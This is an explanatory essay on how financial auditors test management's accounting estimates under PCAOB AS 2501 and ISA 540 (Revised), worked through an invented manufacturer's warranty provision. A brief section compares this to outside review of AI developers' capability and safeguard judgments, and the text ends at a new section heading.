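# How financial auditors evaluate management's accounting estimates and judgments, and what this offers reviewers of AI risk judgments

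## What accounting estimates are and what the auditor must decide

Financial statements report what a company owns, what it owes and what it earned over a period. The company's management prepares them, and an outside auditor examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are fair under the applicable accounting rules. Auditors call these rules the financial reporting framework. Many countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), and the United States uses generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). Some amounts in the statements are easy to check. For example, a bank can confirm a cash balance, and an invoice shows what a machine cost. Other amounts depend on future events or on prices that nobody has quoted, so nobody can observe them directly. Management has to estimate them using a method, data and assumptions, and the results are called accounting estimates.

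### Why accounts contain estimates

Companies close their accounts every year, long before many of their dealings are finished. A bank that lends money for ten years has to report now how much of it will probably never be repaid. A company facing a lawsuit has to decide whether to record a loss before the court rules. An investment fund has to report the fair value of its bonds, roughly the price they would fetch in an ordinary sale on the reporting date, even if they have not traded for months. Divilly's *ISA (Ireland) 540 (Revised December 2018) Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* lists bad debts, losses on long construction contracts, warranty costs and the useful life of an asset among the estimates that auditors meet regularly.

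Waiting for certainty would make the accounts worse. A manufacturer that recorded repair costs only when it paid them would overstate its profit on this year's sales and push the cost into a later year.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies in the United States. Under *AS 2501*, its standard on accounting estimates, even a decision to leave an item out of the accounts can be an estimate. For example, a company that faces a lawsuit and records nothing has made an estimate, just as it would have by recording $5 million.

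Even careful estimates have some imprecision, which auditors call estimation uncertainty. It can be very small, but large uncertainty and subjective assumptions leave room for management bias, which is a lack of neutrality, whether intentional or not. For these reasons, the PCAOB considers estimates to often be among the riskiest areas of an audit, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025).

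### A warranty provision, part by part

An invented manufacturer shows how an estimate fits together. At its year-end, 200,000 of the units it has sold are under warranty. Management assumes that 4% of them will fail before the warranty runs out and that each repair will cost $150. It therefore expects 8,000 repairs and records a provision, which is a liability of uncertain amount or timing:

200,000 × 4% × $150 = $1,200,000

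A bank's estimate of its loan losses is far more complicated, but it has the same parts.

| Part of the estimate | The manufacturer's warranty provision | A bank's loan losses |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Units × failure rate × cost per repair | A model of who will default and how much the bank will then lose |
| Data | Sales records, past repair records | Loan balances, payment histories |
| Assumptions | 4% of units fail; a repair costs $150 | For example, future unemployment and house prices |
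| Management's point estimate | $1.2 million | The single amount that the bank records |

Of the manufacturer's three inputs, only the number of units is close to a fact. The 4% might come from three years of repair records, from engineers' tests of a new component, or from an optimistic guess. The $150 depends on what parts and labour will cost next year.

The last row of the table is itself a judgment. Management might think any failure rate from 3.5% to 4.5% is defensible, which would allow a provision from $1.05 million to $1.35 million. The accounts can show only one figure, and the one management chooses is called management's point estimate.

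### The two standards

Auditors of such figures work mostly under one of two standards. AS 2501 applies to audits under the PCAOB's rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues ISA 540 (Revised), which national bodies adopt with or without changes. The British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes its own edition, currently *ISA (UK) 540* (2025). The Philippine Auditing and Assurance Standards Council (AASC) adopted the 2018 international text as *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019).

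The PCAOB adopted the current AS 2501 in December 2018, replacing three older standards: one from 1988 on estimates in general, also numbered AS 2501; one from 2000 on derivatives and investments in securities; and one from 2003 on fair values. The PCAOB explained in a rulemaking text on govinfo that all three offered similar ways of testing an estimate, but in varying detail. They also predated its risk assessment standards and did not fully fit with them, and practice varied among audit firms.

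The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, approved the new standard in July 2019 for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2020. Much of the change concerned the auditor's attitude. For example, a small wording change in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Auditing Standard 2501* (2019) has auditors "evaluate" and "compare" in places where the older text had them "corroborate", which meant looking for agreement from the start.

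The international revision started with banks. IFRS 9, the international accounting rule on financial instruments, took effect in 2018 and requires banks to record the credit losses they expect. Bank regulators and auditors wanted the IAASB to deal with the audit problems this would raise before the rule took effect. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2018), the board concluded that most if not all of those problems would also arise with other complex estimates, so it rewrote the whole standard. It also did so because inspectors kept finding the same weaknesses in audits of estimates and the board wanted auditors to be more sceptical.

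ISA 540 (Revised) replaced the earlier ISA 540 for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2019. A 2017 draft would have exempted estimates that auditors rated "low" risk from the more detailed work. Some respondents doubted that the threshold would work in practice, and the IAASB dropped it. The final standard covers every accounting estimate and requires more work as the uncertainty and risk increase.

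The IAASB amended ISA 540 (Revised) after revising its general standard on risk assessment in 2019. The amendments mostly aligned concepts and terms and left the auditor's required work unchanged, according to IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026), a survey on whether the standard has achieved its purpose. The board requested responses by June 15, 2026, and aims to complete the review in the fourth quarter of that year, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

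### Reasonable, as opposed to correct

The auditor must decide whether the $1.2 million is reasonable under the financial reporting framework. Neither standard requires the auditor to certify that the amount is correct. The auditor could not do so anyway, because on the day they sign the report, nobody knows how many of the 200,000 units will fail.

"Reasonable" has a technical meaning. In the international text that AASC adopted, an estimate is reasonable when management has appropriately applied the relevant requirements of the framework. Those requirements cover how management made the estimate, including its choice of method, assumptions and data in the company's circumstances, how it selected its point estimate, and what it tells readers about the uncertainty. The PCAOB requires the auditor to evaluate whether the estimate conforms to the framework and is "reasonable in the circumstances",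 and to look for management bias.

Whether an estimate is acceptable depends largely on the accounting framework. If the framework requires the expected cost of repairs, a provision for the worst imaginable case does not comply, however prudent it may look.

Suppose that 5% of the units eventually fail and the repairs cost $1.5 million, $300,000 more than the provision. The shortfall alone does not show that the estimate was unreasonable. Auditors do look back at how earlier estimates turned out, but not to reopen judgments that were appropriate given the information available at the time. The estimate would be open to challenge if management already had test reports at the year-end that indicated a 5% failure rate.

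The other concerns the auditor's own view of the best figure. Suppose the evidence best supports a failure rate of 4.3%, which would mean a provision of $1.29 million. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the standard on evaluating audit results, the $90,000 gap between that figure and management's $1.2 million ordinarily does not count as an error, provided that management's figure is reasonable and management followed the framework in reaching it. Management can therefore choose a figure that the auditor would not have chosen. Because this leaves room for bias, auditors look at the direction of such gaps across all of a company's estimates.

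### Misstatement and materiality

A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the framework requires in an item's amount, classification, presentation or disclosure. It can arise from error or fraud. When the evidence supports a range of reasonable amounts and management's figure falls outside it, the auditor measures the misstatement from the nearest reasonable amount under PCAOB standards. If the evidence supported only failure rates between 5% and 6%, reasonable provisions for the manufacturer would run from $1.5 million to $1.8 million. Management's provision of $1.2 million would then be misstated by $300,000, the difference between it and the bottom of the range.

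Whether that is serious depends on materiality, the size above which an error could be expected to change decisions made by users of the accounts. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". This test is hard to plan an audit around, so under PCAOB's *AS 2105* the auditor also sets a specific amount for the accounts as a whole, after considering the company's earnings and other relevant factors.

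Materiality for the manufacturer is $250,000. Each percentage point in the failure rate changes the estimate by $300,000, so the difference between a 4% and a 5% rate is material, and a rise of about 0.83 of a point is enough to reach materiality. The failure rate is therefore a significant assumption, meaning that a reasonable variation in it would materially change the estimate.

The auditor cannot accept every misstatement below $250,000, because small misstatements add up. Three of $100,000 that all inflate profit would together exceed the limit. A small misstatement can also matter because of its nature. For instance, the PCAOB has auditors consider whether a misstatement turns a loss into a profit or helps management earn a bonus.

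### How sure the auditor has to be

The auditor's opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements as a whole are free of material misstatement. Here "reasonable" describes the auditor's degree of confidence, which is separate from the test for an estimate. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB standard on the auditor's general duties, reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor obtains it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated financial statements, to "an appropriately low level". The PCAOB does not set a percentage for the level of assurance or the level of risk.

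The auditor also needs sufficient appropriate evidence to support the conclusion. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, which must rise with the risk of misstatement, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Repair invoices that the auditor gets directly from an independent workshop are generally more reliable than a summary from the manufacturer's own warranty department. Collecting ten more summaries from that department would not make up for an unreliable one, because more of the same evidence cannot compensate for poor quality. Staff answers to the auditor's questions are useful but never enough on their own. Evidence also includes information that contradicts management, so the auditor must consider the workshop's complaints about a faulty part as well as its invoices.

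Missing evidence does not count in management's favour. An auditor with substantial doubt about an important item must look for more evidence. If the auditor still has no reasonable basis for a conclusion on the accounts as a whole, they qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

### Three ways to test an estimate

Both standards allow the same three approaches, alone or in combination:

- **Testing how management made the estimate.** For the manufacturer, the auditor would trace the 200,000 units to sales records, redo the multiplication and ask what supports the 4% and the $150.
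- **Developing an independent estimate or range.** The auditor works out an amount, or a range of reasonable amounts, and compares it with management's $1.2 million. The PCAOB's term for this is an "independent expectation", the IAASB's an "auditor's point estimate or range".
- **Using later events.** Repairs in the first weeks of the new year can be evidence about the condition of the units at the year-end. The longer the interval, the likelier it is that something else has changed in the meantime.

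The choice among them depends largely on the risk in the estimate and on what the auditor has learned about management's process.

### Two judgments that AI developers make

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, also reach conclusions about things they cannot observe directly. A capability judgment is a developer's conclusion about whether a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. In May 2025 the American developer Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Sonnet 4 could not help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at the level where its policy requires stricter protections. A safeguard-sufficiency judgment is a developer's conclusion that its protections reduce a model's risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic made this kind of judgment on the same day about a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, *Activating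 AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, explains that it could not rule out the dangerous ability in that model, so it put the stricter protections in place and judged them adequate for release. Both kinds of judgment depend on a method, data and assumptions, and the company making them has a commercial interest in the answer. An outside reviewer, meaning a person or body independent of the developer that examines its risk judgments, is therefore in a position similar to an auditor's. Auditors have decades of written procedure for challenging another party's uncertain judgment without claiming to know the true answer. However, they can measure that judgment against an agreed financial reporting framework, and AI risk has no settled equivalent.

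## Assessing the risk in an estimate and using known outcomes

A company's accounts can contain dozens of estimates, and the auditor cannot examine them all in equal depth. Before testing a figure, the auditor assesses how likely it is to be materially misstated and why. The reason determines what work would help, because the risk of a data error in a large computer model calls for different evidence than the risk of an optimistic guess by one manager.

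This assessment covers inherent risk and control risk. Inherent risk is how prone an estimate is to material misstatement before considering the company's controls, which are the checks built into its own work. Control risk is the risk that those checks will fail to prevent or catch a misstatement. When the IAASB revised ISA 540 in 2018, it required auditors to assess the two risks separately for estimates, although its rules at the time let them assess the two together for other items in the accounts.

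### What makes an estimate risky

The international text that AASC adopted places estimates on a "spectrum of inherent risk" and lists factors that move them along it. The first is estimation uncertainty, which tends to be high when the forecast covers many years or when nobody can observe the inputs. It is often lower for a group than for a single item. For example, nobody can tell which of the manufacturer's 200,000 units will break, but the share that will break is easier to predict.

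An estimate is complex if its calculation combines many inputs, draws on several sets of data or needs a specialised model. The risk is greater when management has built the model itself and has little experience of doing so.

An estimate is subjective when the available knowledge leaves management with a choice. The accounting framework can narrow that choice by prescribing a method, but often it does not. The more subjective an estimate is, the more room it leaves for management bias. Changes in the business or the accounting rules can also add risk, because last year's method may no longer fit.

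These factors do not always occur together. The first three rows below follow examples in AASC's text, and the last applies the same factors to the manufacturer.

| Estimate | Estimation uncertainty | Complexity | Subjectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a single lawsuit | High | Low | High |
| Write-down of obsolete stock across many product types | Can be low | High | Low |
| A bank's expected credit losses | High | High | High |
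| The manufacturer's warranty provision | Moderate | Low | Moderate, mainly in the failure rate |

The auditor would concentrate on the systems and data behind the obsolete stock estimate, but nearly all the risk in the lawsuit estimate comes from one judgment about what the court will decide.

Bias and estimation uncertainty are closely related, but the standard treats them differently. Management could in principle eliminate bias, but estimation uncertainty remains however well management does its work. Bias is therefore a possible source of misstatement, and management cannot justify a slanted figure by pointing out that the future is uncertain.

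The size of an estimate is a poor guide to its risk, since a figure may be small only because management has understated it. If the manufacturer had recorded a provision of $200,000, it would be below the $250,000 materiality level but would give the auditor more reason to worry than one of $1.2 million. Uncertainty can also be so great that nobody can make a reasonable estimate. Under the framework, the company may then have to leave the item out of the accounts and explain it in the notes instead.

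If parts of the same estimate carry significantly different risks, the PCAOB expects the auditor's procedures to reflect this. The manufacturer's unit count is fairly low risk because it comes from sales records. The failure rate needs more attention because it is a significant assumption.

The auditor also decides whether any of the risks is serious enough to count as a "significant risk". If so, the auditor must learn about the company's controls over it. If the auditor responds to that risk by testing only the figures and not the controls, the work must include detailed tests, such as reading contracts or redoing calculations.

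### How much a company's controls help

Suppose the manufacturer requires an engineer outside the warranty department to approve the failure rate each year. This control could reduce the risk of a bad figure, but the auditor can lower the assessed risk of misstatement only after testing whether the control works in practice. Without that test, the assessed risk equals the inherent risk.

Controls generally work better against complexity than against subjectivity. A computer can match every unit in the warranty calculation to a sale, but a person has to approve the 4% failure rate, and that person might approve it without much thought or give way to a senior manager. For highly subjective estimates, auditors may therefore rely less on controls and more on testing the figure itself.

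At a large bank, by contrast, the loan-loss model may process so many small balances that the auditor cannot get enough evidence by checking amounts alone. The auditor then also has to test the controls over the model and its data.

### Learning about management's process

The auditor needs to understand how management arrived at the estimate before deciding how to test it. Paragraph 13 of ISA 540 (Revised) starts with what the company has been doing, what the accounting framework requires and whether regulators have their own rules. From this, the auditor works out which estimates the accounts should contain, and may find some that management has missed. If the manufacturer promised free repairs on a new product but the draft accounts have no provision for them, the omission is itself a risk. It may also mean that the company is bad at identifying such risks.

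The auditor then asks how the company makes its estimates:

- Who oversees the process, and do they have the knowledge and authority to challenge management?
- How did management choose its method, data and assumptions, and did it consider alternatives?
- How did it assess the uncertainty and settle on a single figure?
- Which controls apply, and who carries them out?
- Does management compare its earlier estimates with what happened, and does it change anything as a result?

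For the manufacturer, these questions mostly concern the 4% rate. If management changed the rate this year, the auditor asks what new information justified the change. Management also needs to explain an unchanged rate, because three years of repair records may be of little use in predicting repairs to units that contain a new component.

The answers also show where incentives might affect the figure. A large financial institution, for example, might assign valuation to a separate team whose pay does not depend on the products being valued. In a small company, the owner might set every estimate alone, with few controls. That process would be easier to understand, but the owner would have a great deal of influence over the result.

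For a simple estimate, the auditor may only need to interview the responsible managers and follow the calculation from start to finish, but complex models require much more work.

### When the auditor needs a specialist

Auditors know accounting, but an estimate may depend on geology, engineering or the mathematics of insurance. ISA 540 (Revised) requires the auditor to decide whether the team needs specialised skills to assess the risks, plan and carry out the tests, or judge the evidence. The decision depends on factors such as how uncertain the estimate is, how complex the model is and how much judgment goes into the assumptions.

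According to AASC's text, a simple calculation for obsolete stock may not need a specialist, while a bank's expected credit losses or an insurer's liabilities probably will. The manufacturer's estimate falls between these. The auditor can multiply units by failure rate and cost without help, but if the failure rate depends on laboratory tests of a new component, the auditor may need an engineer to judge whether those tests resemble ordinary use.

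### Comparing past estimates with outcomes

Management's record on past estimates is among the most useful information about how it makes them. In a retrospective review, the auditor compares earlier estimates with the actual outcomes and uses the result to assess the risk in this year's estimates.

The auditor first decides how far back to look and in how much detail. For routine items, a comparison of totals may be enough. Riskier estimates deserve a closer look at the data and assumptions behind them, and those that take years to resolve may need a review covering several years. If there is no final outcome yet, as when a lawsuit is still in court, the auditor compares last year's estimate with management's new estimate of the same loss.

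The manufacturer has three earlier provisions for which all the warranties have now expired:

| Provision | Amount recorded | Actual claims | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | $1.00 million | $1.20 million | $200,000 | 16.7% |
| Middle | $1.10 million | $1.30 million | $200,000 | 15.4% |
| Latest | $1.15 million | $1.40 million | $250,000 | 17.9% |

None of these shortfalls exceeds this year's materiality of $250,000, so each might look unimportant on its own. Together they suggest that something in the process regularly makes the estimates too low. If this year's $1.2 million estimate fell short by similar proportions, claims would be about $1.42 million to $1.46 million. That is roughly $220,000 to $260,000 more than estimated, which is close to materiality or slightly above it. At $150 per repair, claims of that size imply a failure rate of 4.7%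 to 4.9%, above the 4.5% that management considers the highest defensible rate.

This projection is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of the right amount because it rests on only three years. Even a process equally likely to come out high or low would fall short three times in a row about one time in eight, if the years are independent. The shortfalls are similar in size, which makes chance a less convincing explanation but does not identify the cause.

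To find the cause, the auditor separates each shortfall into its parts. Management may have undercounted the units, expected too few failures or underestimated repair costs. If the unit counts and repair costs were about right, the expected failure rate was too low, and the auditor knows to challenge that assumption this year. Because low provisions increase reported profit, the auditor also has to consider management bias as well as poor forecasting.

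### Why a wrong outcome does not prove a misstatement

A shortfall alone does not show that an earlier provision was unreasonable. Under ISA 540 (Revised), auditors judge the provision by the information that management had when it finalised the accounts, or could reasonably have obtained and used. For example, if an unusually hot summer after the year-end caused many of the extra failures, those failures would not mean that the earlier accounts were misstated.

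The later shortfalls are therefore harder to excuse than the first. If management already knew that the oldest provision had been too low when it set the latest one, it should have taken that into account. It might have had a good reason not to raise the rate, such as a redesigned part, but the auditor would ask for evidence. If management had no good reason, the auditor may raise the assessed control risk and look for more persuasive evidence about this year's provision.

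Outcomes are less useful for checking fair values. An investment fund might value a bond at $95 in December and sell it for $88 in March because investors' views of the borrower changed in February. The lower price would not show that $95 was wrong in December. The auditor could learn more by checking whether similar investments produced the cash flows management predicted.

### The same review in the fraud standards

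Managers can commit fraud by deliberately misstating estimates, so the fraud standards also call for a retrospective review. PCAOB's *AS 2401* has auditors compare the previous year's estimates with any actual results to look for signs of possible bias. This review applies to estimates for which the auditor has assessed a fraud risk, so it is narrower than the one in ISA 540 (Revised). An auditor who finds possible bias must consider whether its causes create a risk of fraud. For example, management might be adjusting estimates to reach an earnings target.

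The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* lists reviewing estimates for bias among the procedures auditors must perform to address management override, in which managers bypass the company's controls. An independent engineer's approval of the failure rate gives little protection if the finance director can change the rate afterwards.

The international fraud standard, ISA 240, is about to change. The existing version requires a retrospective review of the judgments behind significant estimates, and under AASC's text auditors may combine it with the review under ISA 540 (Revised). The new version, which Malaysia has adopted as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), explicitly makes the review part of applying ISA 540 (Revised), places it among the procedures for assessing fraud risk, and no longer limits it to significant estimates. The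 auditor adjusts the depth of the review to the characteristics of each estimate.

The new version also requires the auditor to return to the results of the retrospective review later in the audit. If there are signs of possible bias, the auditor must consider those results when deciding whether the signs point to a risk of fraud, and must re-evaluate the estimates as a whole. Auditors who already perform a thorough review under ISA 540 (Revised) may need to do little extra comparison work, but they will have to use the review explicitly when assessing fraud.

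IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. For companies that report on a calendar year, the first accounts affected will be for 2027. The IAASB encourages countries to consider adopting it earlier.

### Evidence from after the year-end

In a retrospective review, auditors use the outcomes of old estimates to assess the risk in a new one. Sometimes they can also see part or all of the new estimate's outcome, because they sign their reports some time after the year-end.

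A known outcome can quickly show whether an estimate was reasonable. If a company estimated staff bonuses in December and paid them in January, the payments may be all the evidence the auditor needs. AASC's text also gives the example of a company that sells all its remaining stock of a discontinued product shortly after the year-end. The sale may show how much the stock was worth.

The evidence has to concern conditions at the measurement date, the date the estimate applies to, which for the manufacturer is the year-end. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to consider what changed between that date and the later event.

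Suppose the manufacturer's repair workshop charges more in January than management assumed. If the workshop had agreed the new prices with the company in November, the invoices are good evidence that the $150 was too low at the year-end. If an unexpected parts shortage raised prices in late January, the invoices are much weaker evidence of what management should have expected in December.

Early repairs have similar limits as evidence about the failure rate. The auditor cannot get a year's total just by multiplying two months of repairs by six, because some warranties will expire during the year and units may be more likely to fail at one age than another. Damage from a flood in February would be almost no evidence of the units' condition in December.

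Checking an estimate against later events is not enough when the outcome takes years to emerge. A few weeks of loan payments cannot show how much a bank will lose over ten years. For fair values, a price from after the year-end may reflect news that investors did not have at the measurement date. Auditors who do not use later events to test an estimate must still check whether anything that happened between the year-end and the date they sign their report requires changes to the accounts or disclosure in the notes.

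### Choosing among the three approaches

The choice depends partly on what the auditor has learned about the company's process. If the auditor tested relevant controls, the PCAOB requires the choice to reflect the test results too.

Using later events as evidence is a good option when they resolve most of the uncertainty before the auditor signs the report. It is often the most practical option for simple, short-lived estimates such as the bonuses.

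ISA 540 (Revised) gives several reasons to test management's process. This approach may suit an estimate that covers many similar items, none of them significant individually, or one that comes from routine data processing. It may also suit an estimate when the accounting framework specifies how management should make it. Accurate past estimates are another reason, because they suggest that the current process works. Sometimes the auditor chooses this approach because neither of the others is practical.

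An independent estimate or range becomes more appropriate when the auditor has reasons to doubt management's process. Past estimates may have been poor, or the controls may be weak. Management may have ignored later events that contradict its figure, or failed to deal properly with the uncertainty. This approach is also more appropriate when the auditor has other suitable data or assumptions to build on.

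The manufacturer's provision covers a large number of similar units, which favours testing the process. However, three consecutive shortfalls make it risky to rely on that process for the failure rate. The auditor can use a different approach for each input by tracing the 200,000 units through the company's records, comparing the $150 with invoices from after the year-end, and developing an independent range for the failure rate.

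## Testing how management made the estimate

When auditors test management's process, they follow the estimate from its inputs to the recorded figure and ask whether management had good grounds for each step. They need to understand those steps even for an input they plan to estimate independently, because the PCAOB requires them to consider the company's process and significant assumptions when developing their own figure.

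For the manufacturer, the main difficulty is the failure rate. Its repair records show a rate of 4.8%, but management assumes 4% because its engineers have redesigned a part that often broke. At 4.8%, the company would expect 9,600 repairs and record $1.44 million. Relying on the redesign reduces the provision, and increases profit, by $240,000, just below the materiality level of $250,000.

### The method

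The auditor first asks whether the method complies with the financial reporting framework and suits the item. Multiplying the number of units by the failure rate and the repair cost is a sensible way to estimate the cost of many similar repairs, but it wouldn't work for a single lawsuit. The auditor also checks the arithmetic and, under the international text that AASC adopted, considers whether management's choice of method shows signs of bias.

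Management needs a good reason to change its method. Suppose it used to calculate failures separately for each product line, but this year applied one rate to all 200,000 units. The product lines may now share most of their parts, which would make a single rate sensible. But an average rate may also hide a high failure rate in one product line. If management knows that two methods give significantly different amounts, the auditor has to find out why management chose one over the other.

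### The data

Under the international standard, information is data if someone can observe it directly or obtain it from outside the company. The number of past repairs is data. The 4.8% is close to data, because anyone can get it by dividing one count by another. Using 4.8% to predict future failures would be an assumption, as using 4% is, because both require judging how closely the future will resemble the past.

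Auditors test accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To test accuracy, the auditor picks repairs from the company's records and checks each one against the workshop's invoice. This cannot reveal repairs that the company never recorded, so to test completeness, the auditor picks invoices from the workshop and checks that each repair appears in the records. The PCAOB lets auditors test the company's controls over accuracy and completeness instead, including controls in its computer systems.

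Accurate data can still be too coarse. If the repair records do not show which version of the part each unit contained, nobody can tell from them whether the redesign worked.

The data also has to be relevant to what the estimate measures. Management's 4% is the share of units under warranty at the year-end that will fail later. If the 4.8% counts every failure since the date of sale, the two rates are not comparable, because the 4.8% includes failures that had already been repaired by the year-end. Correcting this would lower the historical rate and help management's case.

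The auditor also checks whether management has changed its source of data since last year and whether it uses the same data in other parts of the accounts. The auditor separately checks that data from outside the company is relevant and reliable. Finally, management may have misunderstood good data, particularly the terms of contracts. If some of the manufacturer's warranties cover parts but not labour, an average cost based on full repairs would be too high for those units.

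### Which assumptions matter, alone and together

Auditors may treat an assumption as significant because the estimate is sensitive to small changes in it. The PCAOB's other examples are assumptions that are susceptible to manipulation or bias, that involve unobservable data or the company's own adjustments to observable data, or that depend on what the company intends and is able to do.

The manufacturer's failure rate is already significant because of its effect on the provision, and it also fits two of these descriptions. Management benefits from a low rate, and it adjusted the observed 4.8% down to 4%. The repair cost matters less because, with 8,000 expected repairs, it would have to be wrong by more than $31, or about 21%, to cause a material error on its own.

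However, the auditor must also judge the assumptions in combination. Suppose the better figure for the repair cost is $155:

| Failure rate | Provision at $150 per repair | Provision at $155 per repair |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1,200,000 | $1,240,000 |
| 4.8% | $1,440,000 | $1,488,000 |

Changing only the cost adds $40,000 and changing only the failure rate adds $240,000, both below the $250,000 materiality threshold. Changing both adds $288,000, which exceeds it. An auditor who approved each assumption because its own effect was below the threshold would miss that the combined effect is material.

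To decide whether an assumption is reasonable, the auditor asks what management based it on and, if management chose from a range, why it chose that value. The auditor then compares the assumption with industry conditions, market information, the company's plans and its past experience, allowing for anything that has changed. The assumption should also be consistent with others used in the accounts and in running the business. For example, if the repair department has budgeted for 9,600 repairs on the same units, its budget assumes a rate of 4.8%, which is inconsistent with the 4% management uses to report profit.

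For critical accounting estimates, broadly those uncertain enough to have a material effect on a company's results, the auditor must also learn how management tested the estimate's sensitivity to changes in the assumptions. If management has never calculated its provision at 4.8%, for example, it has not examined the uncertainty in its estimate closely.

### Testing the effect of the design fix

Reducing the failure rate from 4.8% to 4% means eliminating one sixth of failures, so the auditor can look for evidence that the new part could do this and has begun to.

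| Evidence | Would support the 4% | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of past failures | The old part caused far more than one sixth of them | It caused less than one sixth, so even a perfect fix would fall short |
| Repairs to units with the new part | They fail less often than older units did at the same age | They fail about as often |
| Laboratory tests | The tests imitate ordinary use over the whole warranty period | The tests were short or used mild conditions |
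| Production records | Nearly all units under warranty contain the new part | Only recent units contain it |
| Earlier redesigns | Failures fell by about as much as engineers predicted | The predicted improvements did not appear |

Comparing units at the same age is important because new units might have had few repairs so far only because they have had less time to break.

Production records alone could reveal an error in the estimate. Suppose they show that 80,000 of the 200,000 units contain the new part. The other 120,000 would produce 5,760 failures at the old rate of 4.8%. To keep the total at 8,000, the units with the new part would have to fail at a rate of 2.8%. If they fail at 4% instead, the company should expect 8,960 repairs costing $1.344 million, or $144,000 more than its provision. Management would then have applied the engineers' result to too many units, even if the engineers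 were right about the part.

Paragraph 18 of ISA 540 (Revised), in the text that AASC adopted, prohibits auditors from designing their work to favour evidence likely to confirm management's figure or to exclude evidence that might contradict it. Auditors do not have to assume that management is wrong, but they do have to look where evidence of an error would appear. An auditor who asks the engineering department for documents supporting the 4% will probably receive some, and they may all be genuine. A fairer request would cover every test of the new part, including failed ones, along with the workshop's repair notes and customers' complaints.

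### Assumptions that depend on management's plans

Faced with the production records, management might reply that it will fit the new part to the 120,000 older units at their next routine service. If so, the 4% could be reasonable after all, but it would now depend on the company doing something it has not yet done. The PCAOB sets out what auditors should take into account when an assumption rests on the company's intent and ability to carry out a plan:

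- **Past record.** Has the company finished similar programmes before, or did it announce them and let them lapse?
- **Written plans.** Do budgets, board minutes or other documents from the time include the work?
- **Stated reasons.** Why does management want to do this, and does the explanation make sense?
- **Ability.** Can the company pay for the work, and do laws, regulations or contracts restrict it? If the plan needs a supplier to make 120,000 parts and workshops to fit them, have those businesses committed themselves?

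Fitting the part would avoid 960 repairs and save $144,000, or only $1.20 for each of the 120,000 units. The work would almost certainly cost more than that. Management may have a reason other than saving money, such as safety or the product's reputation, but the auditor would want evidence of it dating from before the provision came into question. The auditor would also ask how the accounts treat the cost of the work.

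An intention is difficult to check because management can hold it sincerely and later abandon it. The four factors direct the auditor to things that can be checked, such as money set aside and signed contracts. The international standard likewise requires the auditor to address both intent and ability when they are relevant, so a sincere plan that the company cannot afford does not support the assumption.

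### Complex models and manual adjustments

The manufacturer's calculation fits on one line, but a bank's loan-loss model may be too complicated to check by reading it. Under AASC's text, the auditor considers whether the design of such a model meets the accounting framework's measurement objective, whether any changes since last year are appropriate and whether management has applied its judgments consistently. The auditor also checks that data and assumptions stay intact throughout the process. For example, an engineer might approve a failure rate of 4%, but a clerk might type 3.4% into the model.

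Managers sometimes adjust a model's output by hand because they believe the model has missed something. Suppose the manufacturer buys a model that forecasts failures from past repairs. The model produces a provision of $1.44 million, and management deducts $240,000 for the design fix. The provision is again $1.2 million, and it depends on the same judgment about the new part.

The auditor needs to know exactly what the model missed and how management worked out the deduction. If the repair data already includes units with the new part, the model's forecast reflects some of the improvement and the manual deduction counts it again. The adjustment must also serve the purpose of the estimate. A deduction for the expected effect of a redesign could do that, but not one that simply brings the provision back to the budgeted amount.

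### How management chose its figure

After testing the inputs, the auditor must also examine why management chose this particular amount and what it told readers about the uncertainty. The manufacturer's management considered rates from 3.5% to 4.5% defensible and picked the middle. A midpoint is neutral only if the range is sound, and this range stops below the 4.8% in the company's own records. Management therefore has to explain why it ruled out the rate the company had experienced.

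If management has not taken appropriate steps to understand or deal with the uncertainty, under the international standard the auditor first asks management for more work, such as analysing failures by part version, reconsidering its figure or improving the disclosures. If the response is still inadequate, the auditor develops an independent estimate or range as far as practicable. The auditor also considers whether the episode reveals a weakness in the company's controls that needs reporting.

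The manufacturer could usefully disclose that the provision depends on a new part with a short history, and state what the provision would be at a 4.8% failure rate. This would help readers judge the risk, but if the 4% rate is unreasonable, disclosure would not make it acceptable.

### Relying on experts

Management often needs experts to make an estimate. Under AASC's text, an expert's assumptions become management's own once management uses them, so management cannot defend the 4% by saying that the engineers supplied it.

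How much the auditor tests an expert's work depends on the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, and on how well the auditor understands the work and knows the field. The engineer who redesigned the part probably knows more about it than anyone else, but also has an interest in its success. Tests by an independent laboratory would carry more weight, if the laboratory received typical parts and not a specially selected batch.

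The PCAOB's requirements for the auditor's own specialists depend on whether the audit firm employs them or engages them from outside. Auditors can find it difficult to judge a specialist's competence when they do not share the expertise. *Does Status Equal Substance?* points out that auditors come across cues that reveal a specialist's social status more readily than their competence.

The PCAOB amended its rules on specialists along with AS 2501. Griffith and Hammersley (2019), in *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists*, explain that auditors must now tell specialists how much responsibility the specialists have for testing the data, methods and assumptions, and give them relevant information about the client. Auditors must also check whether a specialist's work conflicts with other audit evidence. They remain responsible for the overall conclusion, even if they know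 little about the specialist's field.

### Checking the pieces and missing the whole

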